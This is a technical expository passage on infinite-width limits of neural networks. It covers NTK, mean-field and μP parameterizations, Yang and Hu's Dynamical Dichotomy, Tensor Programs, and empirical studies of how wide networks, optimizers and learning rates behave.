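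The same reasoning applies to other architectures. Microsoft calls a parameter matrix-like if two of its dimensions grow with width, and vector-like if only one does. Hidden-layer biases are vector-like, and μP scales them like input weights.

### Why 1/n in every layer gets stuck

Several groups had earlier tried to extend the mean-field limit to deep networks by using 1/n in every layer after the first. This makes the hidden-layer exponents satisfy aₗ + bₗ = 1 instead of 1/2. A hidden preactivation is then a sum of n terms of size 1/n with random signs, so its size is about 1/√n. With ReLU or tanh units, the values shrink by another factor of √n in each further layer. At width 10,000, preactivations of size 1 in the first hidden layer become 0.01 in the second and 0.0001 in the third. The gradients also vanish, so the network stays at its initialization.

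In *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021) made this precise. They proved that if a network has at least four layers of weights, the usual zero-mean random initialization and constant learning rates, its function either keeps its initial value or explodes in the limit. The earlier papers avoided the problem with unusual initializations, such as correlated weights.

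Hajjar and colleagues compared several ways to make the network train. Starting the weights from a distribution with a nonzero mean works, but all entries of a hidden matrix receive the same update in the limit. Leaving the biases unscaled also works, but the updates depend only weakly on the input data. In experiments on image classification, both behaviors hurt learning.

A better way to make a deep mean-field network move away from its starting point is to use a very large learning rate, growing as a power of the width, for the first step only. Hajjar and colleagues proved that the network then trains like a μP network modified by subtracting the initial hidden weights after the first step. Their experiments showed large differences between activation functions, which the theory does not explain.

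### The Dynamical Dichotomy

Stability requires r ≥ 0. Yang and Hu proved that stable and nontrivial abc-parameterizations fall into two classes, a result they call the Dynamical Dichotomy. If r = 0, the features change by an amount that doesn't vanish with width, and no fixed kernel describes training. If r > 0, all features stay fixed and training becomes kernel gradient descent.

Yang and Hu define the kernel regime through the output alone, which must follow kernel gradient descent with the same kernel for all training data. A linear network can meet this definition while its features move. If φ is the identity and only the input weights of a shallow network are trained, the output is linear in those weights, so it follows kernel gradient descent exactly. Under μP, the hidden units still move by order one. The theorem that feature learning and the kernel regime exclude each other therefore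 doesn't follow from the definitions alone and requires nonlinear units.

The dichotomy also excludes limits between the two. For example, no stable abc-parameterization has a limit that adds a second-order correction to the kernel rule, so that the change in the function depends on the square of χ. More generally, the current function and the next training example determine the next function in the kernel regime, but not with feature learning. Yang and Hu illustrate this with two ReLU networks that both output zero everywhere. One is a newly initialized wide μP network, which a training step will change. In the other, extreme training steps have pushed every unit into the range where ReLU is flat, so its gradients are zero and it can no longer learn.

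As Karkada noted, the settings between NTP and μP become lazy in the limit. Yang and Hu's version of this family has one parameterization for each r from 0 to 1/2, in which the features in every layer move by n^(−r). Their formula for the limiting kernel implies that every member with r > 0 trains with exactly the NTK.

Features can freeze very slowly as width increases. With r = 0.05, widening a network from 100 to 10,000 units reduces the movement of its features by only about a fifth, so someone measuring them over this range might well conclude that they don't freeze.

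Different parameterizations can also give different kernel limits. Under SP with a learning rate of 1/n, the input weights change too slowly to affect training in the limit, so the limiting kernel is the NTK without the input layer's contribution. With some other exponents, only training the output layer has any effect, so the limit is the same as training a new output layer on random features.

### What Tensor Programs contribute

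To prove all this, Yang and Hu needed to know how a deep network behaves over many training steps. This is hard because the forward pass multiplies by a random matrix W and the backward pass by its transpose Wᵀ. After one step, the activations entering a layer depend on W, so the usual central limit argument no longer applies.

A simple case shows the effect. Let W have independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n, and let z be a vector that doesn't depend on W. Coordinate i of WWᵀz is

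zᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² + (terms containing products of different entries of W).

The sum of squares has n terms averaging 1/n, so it approaches 1. The remaining terms have random signs and add up to Gaussian noise with about the same variance as the entries of z. The result is therefore z plus noise. If the backward pass used an independent random matrix in place of Wᵀ, only the noise would remain.

The Tensor Programs framework, which Yang developed in a series of papers, accounts for such terms automatically. A Tensor Program is a computation built from three kinds of instruction: multiply a vector by a random matrix or its transpose, apply a function to each coordinate, and average over coordinates. In a very wide network, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from a single random variable. The framework gives a rule for computing this variable after each instruction, including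 the correction for W and Wᵀ. Averages over the n coordinates converge to the corresponding expected values, a result called the Master Theorem.

Earlier papers in the series applied this method to an untrained network. The first forward pass yields Neal's Gaussian process, and the first backward pass yields the NTK. Yang and Hu wrote the entire training run as one program.

For a shallow μP network with one-dimensional inputs, the outcome is short enough to write down. The infinite network reduces to a single random unit with input weight u and output weight v, which start as independent standard Gaussians:

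fₜ(ξ) = E[vₜ φ(uₜξ)],

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − ηχₜ φ(uₜξₜ),  uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηχₜ vₜ φ′(uₜξₜ) ξₜ.

This is the mean-field limit with discrete training steps instead of continuous time. If φ is the identity, u and v always remain linear combinations of their initial values, vₜ = Av₀ + Bu₀ and uₜ = Cv₀ + Du₀, so the four numbers A, B, C and D describe an infinitely wide network that learns features. Its output is (AC + BD)ξ.

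For example, we can train this network repeatedly on the input 1 with target 1, using η = 0.25 and χ = f − 1. It starts with A = D = 1 and B = C = 0, so its output is 0. After one step, B and C are 0.25 and the output is 0.5. After two steps, the output is about 0.773. A network that kept its initial kernel would reach only 0.75. This network gets further because the weight changes in the first step make the second step more effective.

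The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical with nonlinear units. Each training step nests the activation function inside itself again, and even for polynomial activations the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. Yang and Hu could therefore check their nonlinear limits only over a few steps. They used quadratic units and compared the limits with the average of 100 finite networks of width 1,024 or 4,096. The finite networks agreed with the theory, although the quadratic networks approached their limit more slowly than linear ones.

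### How the proof runs, and what it assumes

Yang and Hu begin the classification by finding which exponents keep the random network at a constant scale. They then apply the Master Theorem to the program for the whole training run and treat the two values of r separately.

For r > 0, the random variables that describe the features remain the same as at initialization after any number of steps. Each step therefore changes the output by −ηχ times a fixed function of the two inputs, called the kernel. Yang and Hu give the kernel explicitly as a sum of contributions from the layers.

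For r = 0, it is enough to find one training run that changes the features and violates the kernel rule. Yang and Hu vary η in a single training step. As η increases from zero, the mean square of the last layer's features moves away from its initial value, which shows feature learning. Under the kernel rule, the change in the output would be exactly proportional to η. They show that the output's third derivative with respect to η isn't zero, so the rule fails. With tanh units, one can also see this directly, because the preactivations move in proportion to η but tanh never exceeds 1, so the features can't keep growing in proportion.

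The theorem covers only tanh and a smoothed version of ReLU because this last part of the proof requires checking the signs of several Gaussian averages, which Yang and Hu did for these two functions. They expect the result to hold for other nonlinear units. Deriving the limits themselves requires much weaker assumptions.

Other conditions restrict the theorem more seriously. It holds for a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity. Yang and Hu cite work on a toy model in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but at a width of 10,000 the logarithm is only about 9, so a real training run could easily be long enough for such effects. The theorem also assumes plain SGD with learning rates that don't change over time, and its definition of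 a stable parameterization requires the logits to stay bounded.

### Adam and other optimizers

Most large networks train with Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. The first step uses almost only the sign of each entry. Small gradients can therefore produce large updates, so one might guess that Adam keeps wide networks out of the kernel regime.

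Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, showed that the same dichotomy holds for any optimizer that processes the gradient entry by entry, including SGD and Adam. In the kernel regime, the function still determines its own next change, but that change need not be linear in the slope of the loss. μP also has a version for these optimizers, and its limit still has the most feature learning.

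The existing Tensor Programs could not express Adam's updates to the hidden weights. With a single training example, the gradient of a hidden matrix has entries gᵢxⱼ, and the sign of each entry is the product of the signs of gᵢ and xⱼ, but with a batch, each entry is a sum of such products, and its sign doesn't factor. Yang and Littwin added an instruction that builds a matrix by applying any function to pairs of coordinates, and proved a new Master Theorem for it. The theorem provided a foundation for *Tensor Programs V*, which had derived μP for Adam by an intuitive argument. Yang and Littwin also gave the kernel and μP limits for general architectures, whereas Yang and Hu had treated only multilayer perceptrons in detail.

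### Does the feature-learning limit perform better?

Yang and Hu acknowledge that their definition of feature learning is weak. It requires the features to change in some training run, but the change need not be useful. They therefore tested the μP limit on two tasks that depend on learned features, using networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity so that they could compute the limit exactly.

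One task was Word2Vec, in which the hidden layer supplies the word vectors. Yang and Hu trained on two extracts from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, text8 with 71,291 distinct words and the larger fil9 with 142,276. They then tested the vectors on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". For the infinite-width network, they used a finite network with two hidden units per distinct word and a special initialization, which computes the same function as the limit.

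On text8, the networks answered 41.6% of the questions correctly at width 256, 42.6% at width 1,024 and 43.3% in the μP limit. On fil9 the figures were 54.2%, 55.7% and 56.5%. Quadrupling the width closed more than half of the gap to the limit on both datasets. Yang and Hu used the same hand-picked settings at every width, so some of the improvement could be because those settings suit wide networks better.

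The kernel limits scored zero, but this was a foregone conclusion, since random word vectors amount to guessing from the whole vocabulary.

The other task was a fairer test of the kernel limits, because the output layer stays in place after pretraining, so a kernel network can benefit from pretraining too. The task used Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In each test, the network was given one example of each of five characters and had to classify new drawings of them, so guessing would score 20%. Yang and Hu pretrained the networks with first-order MAML, a method for finding starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task.

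| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process limit, ReLU | 47.6% |
| NTK limit, ReLU | 47.8% |
| Linear, width 2 | 55.3% |
| Linear, width 8 | 64.5% |
| Linear, width 32 | 66.2% |
| Linear, width 512 | 66.4% |
| Linear, width 8,192 | 66.4% |
| Linear, μP limit | 66.4% |

Even a linear network with two hidden units beat both kernel limits, which used nonlinear units. On this task, learning features mattered far more than nonlinearity.

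The results are less informative about the benefits of width. Accuracy barely improves after width 32, and from width 128 on, the finite networks are indistinguishable from the limit. The reported averages also exclude runs more than one standard deviation from the mean, which makes the results look more consistent than they were. Yang and Hu tuned the initialization and learning rate separately at each finite width, so these networks represent SP as much as μP.

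## Do wider networks get better under every scaling?

Atanasov and colleagues, at Harvard's Kempner Institute, showed that the choice of parameterization alone can make wider networks perform worse, even though larger models have generally performed better. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and whose width is the number of channels, or filters, in each layer. They trained a 64-channel network on CIFAR-10 for a few epochs (passes through the data), then trained wider versions, following NTP in one series and μP in the other and keeping every other setting fixed. Both series started from the same 64-channel network and training run. As width increased, the loss on held-out test images rose under NTP and fell under μP.

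The difference comes from how much each training step changes the features. Under NTP, a step changes them a quarter as much at 1,024 channels as at 64, while under μP it changes them by the same amount at both widths.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison using convolutional networks of depth four. The NTP and μP networks coincided at width 128. Wider networks trained more slowly and made more errors on test images under NTP, but trained slightly faster under μP.

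Both experiments cover only the early part of training, so a wide NTP network might just be slow and catch up later. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) give evidence against this in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained NTP networks large enough to fit all the training data. On 4,000 images of dogs and horses, with widths up to 1,024, performance improved with width at first and then began to deteriorate. The deterioration was stronger on a second task, telling odd from even house-number digits with 1,000 training images, where they could test widths up to 4,096.

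Widening under NTP isn't always harmful, though. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) varied the width of several architectures on CIFAR-10. In most cases, performance kept improving with width under both NTP and SP. The exception was a convolutional network without pooling (averaging each channel over all positions in the image), which did best at an intermediate width under NTP.

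Widening a network makes the trained function depend less on the random starting weights, which helps under any of these scalings. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that this random variation shrinks as 1/√n in both the lazy and the feature-learning regime. Under NTP, widening also reduces feature learning, which hurts on tasks that benefit from it. The gain from reduced randomness can outweigh this loss across the whole range of widths tested. But if a finite network outperforms its kernel limit, performance must get worse at some greater width, because the network approaches that limit as width grows.

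### Three claims about a limit

Discussions of infinite width often conflate three claims: that a limit exists, that networks of practical width are close to it, and that it performs well. Yang and Hu proved that both NTP and μP have a limit for any fixed number of training steps. Whether practical networks are close to that limit has to be measured, and the answer can change with the task and the length of training. A limit can also exist but perform badly, or perform well while every network that anyone can afford to train is too narrow to resemble it.

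A finding that wider networks do better doesn't show that they are close to their infinite-width limit either. If performance is still improving noticeably with width, the networks are some distance from that limit.

### How near networks come to the feature-learning limit

Vyas and colleagues ran the main early test of how closely finite μP networks match their infinite-width limit. They used the widest network they had trained as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one, and also checked that the differences between successive widths shrank. In most of their experiments, each example appeared only once or was heavily altered when repeated, as is common in training large models. The table shows how wide the networks had to be for their loss curves to roughly coincide.

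| Data | Network | Length of training | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes with altered images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | Transformer of depth four | One pass | About 4,000 |

These widths are within the range that practitioners use. GPT-3, for comparison, has a width of 12,288.

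Two networks can have the same average loss but make mistakes on different examples, so Vyas and colleagues also tracked the logit of the correct answer on individual test examples. These logits converged as width grew on all three datasets. In a late layer of the CIFAR-5m networks, the preactivations had a Gaussian distribution at initialization, which they would have kept in the kernel limit. After training, the distribution was clearly non-Gaussian and had nearly the same shape at every width.

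With a high learning rate and small batches, the loss jumps up and down from step to step. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even these jumps were the same across μP networks of different widths, but not across SP networks.

On the harder tasks, networks of different widths followed the same loss curve at first, and then the narrower ones fell behind. The same happened with transformers trained on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. A network can thus be near its infinite-width limit after 1,000 steps and far from it after 100,000, and the width needed to stay near it grows with the length of training.

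Vyas and colleagues found further problems when they repeated the data. After many passes over 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the training loss didn't converge even at the largest widths, although the test loss did. When they used 50,000 images and gave half of them noisy labels, some groups of narrow networks outperformed equally large groups of wide ones on test images. So μP doesn't guarantee that wider is better once networks start to memorize errors in their data.

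For ImageNet and Wikitext-103, they also fitted the training loss after a fixed amount of training with

loss = C n^(−β) + D,

where D estimates the loss of an infinitely wide network after the same amount of training. The fit was excellent, with R² above 0.99. They wanted to rule out a slow drift with no endpoint, since differences between successive widths can shrink forever without the total settling down, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. An exponent well above zero is evidence against such a drift.

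Theory predicts β = 1 for networks close enough to the limit that only the leading correction matters. The measured exponents differed significantly from 1 and from each other, so late in training these networks were not that close.

### Why many narrow networks don't add up to a wide one

Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks trained from different starting weights, called an ensemble, reduces the error due to random variation. Vyas and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single narrow networks, but that one wide network did better still, so random variation is not the only drawback of a narrow network. On ImageNet, the benefit of adding members had mostly run out by the third. The narrow networks shared the remaining error, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width.

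They traced this bias in a small network with its output scaled up to make training lazy. The task was to learn a quadratic polynomial in five variables. In the lazy regime the kernel K is fixed, and each of its eigenvectors has a part of the target to learn. If cₖ is the size of the part along eigenvector k, and λₖ the eigenvalue, the loss at time t is

L(t) = Σₖ cₖ² e^(−2λₖt).

The eigenvectors differed with width, and in narrow networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which would make those networks slower. Smaller eigenvalues could also have made them slower, but the eigenvalues were almost the same at every width.

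For example, suppose there are only two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and a wide network has 10% of the target in the slow direction while a narrow one has 20%. At t = 5, the fast part has practically vanished in both. The remaining losses are 0.1 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.037 and 0.2 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.074, so the narrow network has twice the loss. Averaging many narrow networks doesn't help, because their kernels are all shifted in the same way.

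Vyas and colleagues found a similar pattern in the kernels of their trained CIFAR-5m networks, where the eigenvalues again hardly varied with width but the alignment with the target did. This is weaker evidence than the polynomial case because they calculated how fast a model with the final kernel would learn, whereas the real kernel changes throughout training.

Geiger and colleagues had reported the opposite about ensembles. They found that averaging 20 networks of intermediate width gave about the same improvement as widening a single one. They trained fully connected networks on 10,000 images of clothing until the network classified every training image correctly by a set margin. Training for that long may explain the disagreement, because a bias that comes from learning some directions slowly matters most when training ends before those directions are learned, as it usually does when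 each example appears only once.

### Newer optimizers

The tests by Vyas and colleagues used SGD and Adam. More recent optimizers such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon transform the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole, instead of rescaling each entry separately. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derived the μP rules for these optimizers and trained transformers of widths 128 to 4,096 on 100 million tokens of web text. All widths used the same base learning rate, which is the rate at width 128 from which μP derives the others. Under μP, the loss curves had a consistent shape, and wider networks always did better. Under SP, which matched μP at width 128, training became unstable as the width grew.

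For this comparison, Qiu and colleagues had Shampoo and SOAP process each weight matrix in blocks of 128 by 128. When SOAP treated each matrix as a whole, μP failed to keep the size of feature updates constant across widths, even at the start of training. SOAP first rotates the gradient into new coordinates. In the infinite-width limit, the rotated gradient has only a few nonzero entries, because the width is far larger than the number of examples used for the update. But a batch for a language model often contains millions of tokens, far more than the width, and most entries are nonzero. SOAP therefore has a well-defined μP limit, but networks of practical width do not resemble it. Fixed-size blocks reduce the problem because widening the network adds more blocks without changing what happens inside each one.

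### How far standard networks are from the kernel limit

Real networks are much further from their infinite-width limit under NTP. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* notes that NTP networks depart from this limit after only a few training steps, particularly with cross-entropy loss, while μP networks stay close to theirs for long periods.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested practical predictions of the kernel limit. One is that natural gradient descent, an optimizer that uses information about curvature, converges fast. Theory guarantees this if the network's gradients change little near the initial weights, with a measure of the change staying below 1/2. In a shallow ReLU network with only 16 training points, the measure was still above 1/2 at a width of 10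 million. The theoretical bound on the change falls only as n^(−1/6), where n is the width, so halving the bound requires a network 64 times as wide. For a WideResNet, a common image classifier, trained on 400 images, the measure was many orders of magnitude too large, and it increased with more data.

Kernel theory is also supposed to guide decisions under uncertainty, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, gets only that action's reward as feedback, and has to balance exploring uncertain options against exploiting good ones. The theory gives a formula for how much to explore. With this formula, the algorithm explored so much that it often did no better than choosing at random, and raising the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A small constant amount of exploration worked best.

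The third test was about forgetting, the tendency of a network that learns tasks in sequence to get worse at the earlier ones. Some researchers had suggested that very wide networks forget less because they are lazy. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a shallow network on rotated images of digits, where both forgetting and the relative movement of the weights fell as width increased. But WideResNets trained to high accuracy on each task did not forget less as they got wider.

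The first two results don't measure distance from the limit directly. The convergence condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast training, and the exploration formula comes from worst-case bounds that may be loose. The forgetting experiment is more informative because Wenger and colleagues also tracked the weights. In the WideResNets, the weights still moved far from their initial values, even at widths beyond those used in practice. The study did not test μP, so its negative results apply to the kernel limit and not to infinite-width theory in general.

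### Where kernels match or beat finite networks

A limit that real networks don't resemble could still make good predictions. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared finite networks with two kernels, the NTK and the covariance function of Neal's Gaussian process. The accuracies below are the best they obtained for each kernel on CIFAR-10, using altered copies of the training images. The last column compares the kernels with finite networks trained at a small learning rate without further improvements.

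| Architecture | NTK | Gaussian process kernel | Better in the basic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61.5% | 62.4% | Kernels |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 70.5% | 73.2% | Kernels |
| Convolutional, pooling | 83.7% | 84.8% | Finite network |

The kernels outperformed fully connected networks mainly because they have no random variation, since an ensemble of finite networks closed the gap. An ensemble of convolutional networks with pooling clearly outperformed the best kernels. Adding weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and stopping training early raised the accuracy of convolutional networks without pooling by 10 to 15 percentage points, enough to overtake the kernels.

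A convolutional network uses the same filter everywhere, so shifting an image shifts the pattern of activations. In the infinite-width kernel limit, this property has no effect on the predictions of a network without pooling. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that only narrow networks far from the kernel regime benefited from it.

Geiger and colleagues found a similar split when they varied the output scale α over 11 orders of magnitude. Fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features. Chizat and colleagues had expected feature learning to perform better in general.

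Kernels do especially well with little data. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier based on the NTK beat both the corresponding finite networks and random forests, the previous best method, on a standard collection of small datasets. With between 10 and 640 training images from CIFAR-10, a convolutional NTK beat ResNet-34 by 1 to 3 percentage points.

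This advantage may not last as the dataset grows. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran measured how test error falls with the number of training images m on the dog-and-horse task, and fitted it with m^(−β). They found that β was 0.307 for a finite network and 0.213 for its infinite-width NTK. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the network's error to 49% of its former value and the kernel's to 61%. A kernel that started with 20% lower error than the network would lose its lead once the dataset had grown about elevenfold. The same kernel can therefore beat the same network at one dataset size and lose to it at a larger one, so a comparison at a single size can't show which will have the lower error at another.

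The network's exponent barely changed with width, from 0.276 at width 16 to 0.279 at width 1,024. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran point out that the kernel equivalence requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice it is usually much smaller.

Most researchers attribute the kernels' weakness to their inability to learn features. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes this. An infinitely wide network has infinitely many frozen features, and Sernau argues that training can select the useful ones instead of creating them. In experiments, NTKs did worse than even those finite networks that could not learn features, so something else must have contributed. Sernau blames weak optimizers such as SGD, and reports that a new infinite-width limit based on Adam-like training performs as well as finite networks.

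The optimizer can't explain every gap between the network and its kernels. When Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran trained both with the same version of SGD, the network still improved faster with more data. Selecting features also can't replace learning them in transfer learning, because pretraining gives no advantage in the kernel limit once the output layer is replaced.

### How well the feature-learning limit performs

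Yang and Hu's exact calculations for Word2Vec and Omniglot favored the feature-learning limit, but they used linear networks. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows how to compute the limit at the end of training for nonlinear networks trained with weight decay.

Training then stops where the shrinking of the weights exactly balances the gradient of the loss. At that point, the weight vector θ is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇f(ξᵢ) at the training inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, and it follows that f(ξ) is proportional to θ · ∇f(ξ). Combining the two gives

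f(ξ) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(ξ, ξᵢ),

where K is the tangent kernel at the end of training and the aᵢ are numbers that depend on the remaining errors. The trained network is therefore a kernel method after all, but with a kernel that training has adapted to the data. Without weight decay, the formula fails.

Lauditi and colleagues solved the equations for K in an infinite-width limit that learns features, for fully connected and convolutional networks. On benchmark datasets, the adapted kernels had a lower test loss than two frozen kernels, the NTK and the Gaussian process kernel. They also closely predicted the outputs of a network of width 5,000 trained on a small task, with 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. Nobody has computed this limit for large language models, and the case that it would perform well there rests on extrapolating from finite widths.

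## Which limit do networks trained the standard way follow?

Many developers train in SP rather than NTP or μP. They use one learning rate for all the weights and search for the best rate again at each model size. According to Yang and Hu, this rate must fall at least as fast as 1/n, so wide networks in SP should behave like kernel methods.

In practice, networks trained the standard way don't behave as the kernel limit predicts. Their best learning rate usually falls more slowly with width n than the 1/n that this limit requires, often at about 1/√n, and their features keep changing even at large widths. Yang and Hu pointed out that their result concerns the infinite-width limit, so it doesn't contradict feature learning at finite width. But this doesn't explain why learning rates that the theory predicts to be unstable keep working as networks grow.

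In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the loss function. Yang and Hu tested their prediction with squared-error loss, but classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, which tolerates very large logits.

### Why cross-entropy tolerates growing logits

Let the learning rate be ηn^(−α), where η doesn't depend on the width. The theoretical rate corresponds to α = 1, and the rate common in practice to α = 1/2.

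One SGD step on a training example changes each output weight by −ηn^(−α)χ times the activation it multiplies, where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit. When the network processes the same example again, these changes add up over n activations of order one, so the logit moves by about n^(1−α)χ. At α = 1 this movement doesn't depend on the width, but at α = 1/2 it grows like √n.

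What happens next depends on χ. For squared error, up to a constant factor,

χ = f − y,

so a logit far from its target produces an equally large slope. For cross-entropy,

χ = σ(f) − y,

where σ(f) is the probability that the network assigns to a class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This slope always lies between −1 and 1.

If a network has width 10,000, α = 1/2, η = 1 and activations whose mean square is 1, and only its output weights are trained, each step on an example changes a logit by −100χ. Under squared error, an error of 1 becomes 1 − 100 = −99 after one step, then 9,801, then about −970,000. Under cross-entropy with two equally likely classes, χ is −1/2 for the correct class, so its logit rises by 50 while the other falls by 50. The wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, χ is practically zero, and further steps on this example have almost no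 effect. A similar example from the other class can push the logits back, but no single step can move either logit by more than 100.

The gradient reaching the hidden layers is proportional to χ times the output weights. Under squared error, χ explodes, so the activations grow too. Under cross-entropy, the gradient does not explode as long as the output weights stay near their initial size of roughly 1/√n. A training step changes each output weight by about n^(−α), which is no larger than 1/√n if α is at least 1/2.

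The distance that the features move follows from the same rule as for other parameterizations. For the hidden weights, it is

n × (learning rate) × (size of output weights) = n × n^(−α) × 1/√n = n^(1/2−α).

At α = 1/2, the size of this change doesn't depend on the width, so every hidden matrix keeps changing the features as the network widens. Updates to the input weights lack the factor n, so they change the first layer's features by only n^(−1/2−α), which shrinks toward zero with width. The table gives the orders of magnitude at width 10,000.

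| Change during training, cross-entropy | α = 1 | α = 3/4 | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Features in later hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Features in the first hidden layer | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

If α falls below 1/2, the hidden layers' activations also grow without bound as width increases. At α = 1/4 and width 10,000, activations in the second hidden layer change by about 10 after one step, those in the third by about 100 and those in the fourth by about 1,000. The larger activations then produce larger gradients, which increase the activations further.

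Haas and colleagues distinguish three regimes for networks with at least two hidden layers. If α is at least 1, training is stable under both cross-entropy and squared error, and the features stay fixed. Under cross-entropy, if α is at least 1/2 but less than 1, the logits grow without bound but the activations and gradients don't, which they call controlled divergence. If α is below 1/2, training is catastrophically unstable. Under squared error, training is catastrophically unstable for any α below 1.

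A network with one hidden layer has no n × n matrix that could diverge, so it can be trained with cross-entropy loss even at a learning rate that stays constant as width grows. The first step raises the output weights to order one. From the second step on, the gradients passed back through these weights are large enough to change the hidden units by order one.

The formal statement in the paper's appendix also lists the training loss as bounded under controlled divergence, but the main text of the final version omits this. The loss can't stay bounded for every sequence of examples. If one step raises the logit of one class by √n, and the next example is similar but belongs to another class, the network gives the wrong class a high probability. Cross-entropy is then about equal to the gap between the two logits, which grows with width. This growth doesn't make training unstable, because the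 weight updates depend only on the loss's slope.

### How the new limit escapes the Dynamical Dichotomy

At α = 1/2, SP has a limit that learns features. The Dynamical Dichotomy doesn't rule this out, because it covers only parameterizations with bounded logits, and here the logits explode. Yang and Hu's definition of stability groups this case with those where the activations explode too, but Haas and colleagues showed that the two cases behave very differently under cross-entropy.

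Unlike a μP network, an SP network doesn't start from the zero function in the limit. Its logits soon grow so large that their initial values become negligible, but those values affect the slope in the first step.

Tensor Programs can't handle quantities that diverge, so to prove that the limit exists, Haas and colleagues divide the changes in the logits by n^(1−α), which makes them converge. Recovering the probabilities requires multiplying the rescaled logits by a factor that goes to infinity, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1. The slopes σ(f) − y therefore also converge and can go back into the program as ordinary numbers. The proof assumes SGD, a smoothed version of ReLU, and a number of steps and a batch size that don't grow with width. For α below 1/2, Haas and colleagues give only a heuristic argument that training diverges.

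A network in this limit memorizes a training example after a single step and is completely certain of its answer. Haas and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why trained networks are often overconfident, and that wide μP networks may give more accurate probabilities. They also suggest that growing logits may be why some language model developers add a penalty on large logits, known as the z-loss. They didn't test these ideas directly.

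### Explanations that don't fit

Haas and colleagues found the largest discrepancy in networks with only one hidden layer, after a single pass through the data. This is evidence against the explanation that the discrepancy comes from finite width, with small departures from the limit building up over many layers or training steps.

Another candidate is the catapult effect, which Lewkowycz and colleagues described in 2020 for networks trained with squared error. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. If the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, gradient descent overshoots and the loss rises. In NTP networks of finite width, this can move the weights into a flatter region, where the same learning rate is small enough for the loss to fall again.

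Lewkowycz and colleagues studied this effect in a linear network with one hidden layer that trains repeatedly on one example. Haas and colleagues worked out the same model in SP. Let λ be the sum of the squared weights divided by n, which is of order one at the start. Ignoring a small correction, one step multiplies the error by

1 − nη′λ,

where η′ is the learning rate. The error shrinks only if η′ is below 2/(nλ). For rates well above this, λ generally grows in the first steps instead of falling, so there is no flatter region to land in. With λ = 1, a width of 10,000 and a learning rate of 1/√n, the factor is again −99. In simulations, the largest stable learning rate fell as 1/n, as the formula suggests. The catapult effect can rescue some large learning rates in NTP, but it doesn't explain a rate of 1/√n in SP.

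A third explanation is that weight updates gradually stop aligning with the activations they multiply. This is still disputed; Haas and colleagues found that the alignment depended little on width.

### Learning rates measured in practice

Haas and colleagues trained ReLU multilayer perceptrons with up to ten layers of weights and widths up to 16,384 on CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST and an artificial classification task. They also trained GPT-style transformers of widths 256, 1,024 and 4,096 on about 1.4 billion tokens of web text. The largest transformer had 1.4 billion parameters. Nearly all runs made a single pass through the data.

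These transformers contain LayerNorm steps, which rescale each activation vector to a standard mean and spread, then multiply each coordinate by a trainable number called a gain. The table shows the simple power of the width that best fit the optimal learning rate in SP.

| Network | Optimizer | Loss | Best learning rate falls roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep perceptron | SGD | Squared error | 1/n |
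| Deep perceptron | SGD | Cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| Deep linear perceptron | SGD | Cross-entropy | 1/n |
| Random features, only the output layer trains | SGD | Either | 1/n |
| GPT | SGD | Cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| Deep perceptron | Adam | Either | 1/n |
| GPT, trainable LayerNorm | Adam | Cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| GPT, fixed LayerNorm | Adam | Cross-entropy | Close to 1/n |

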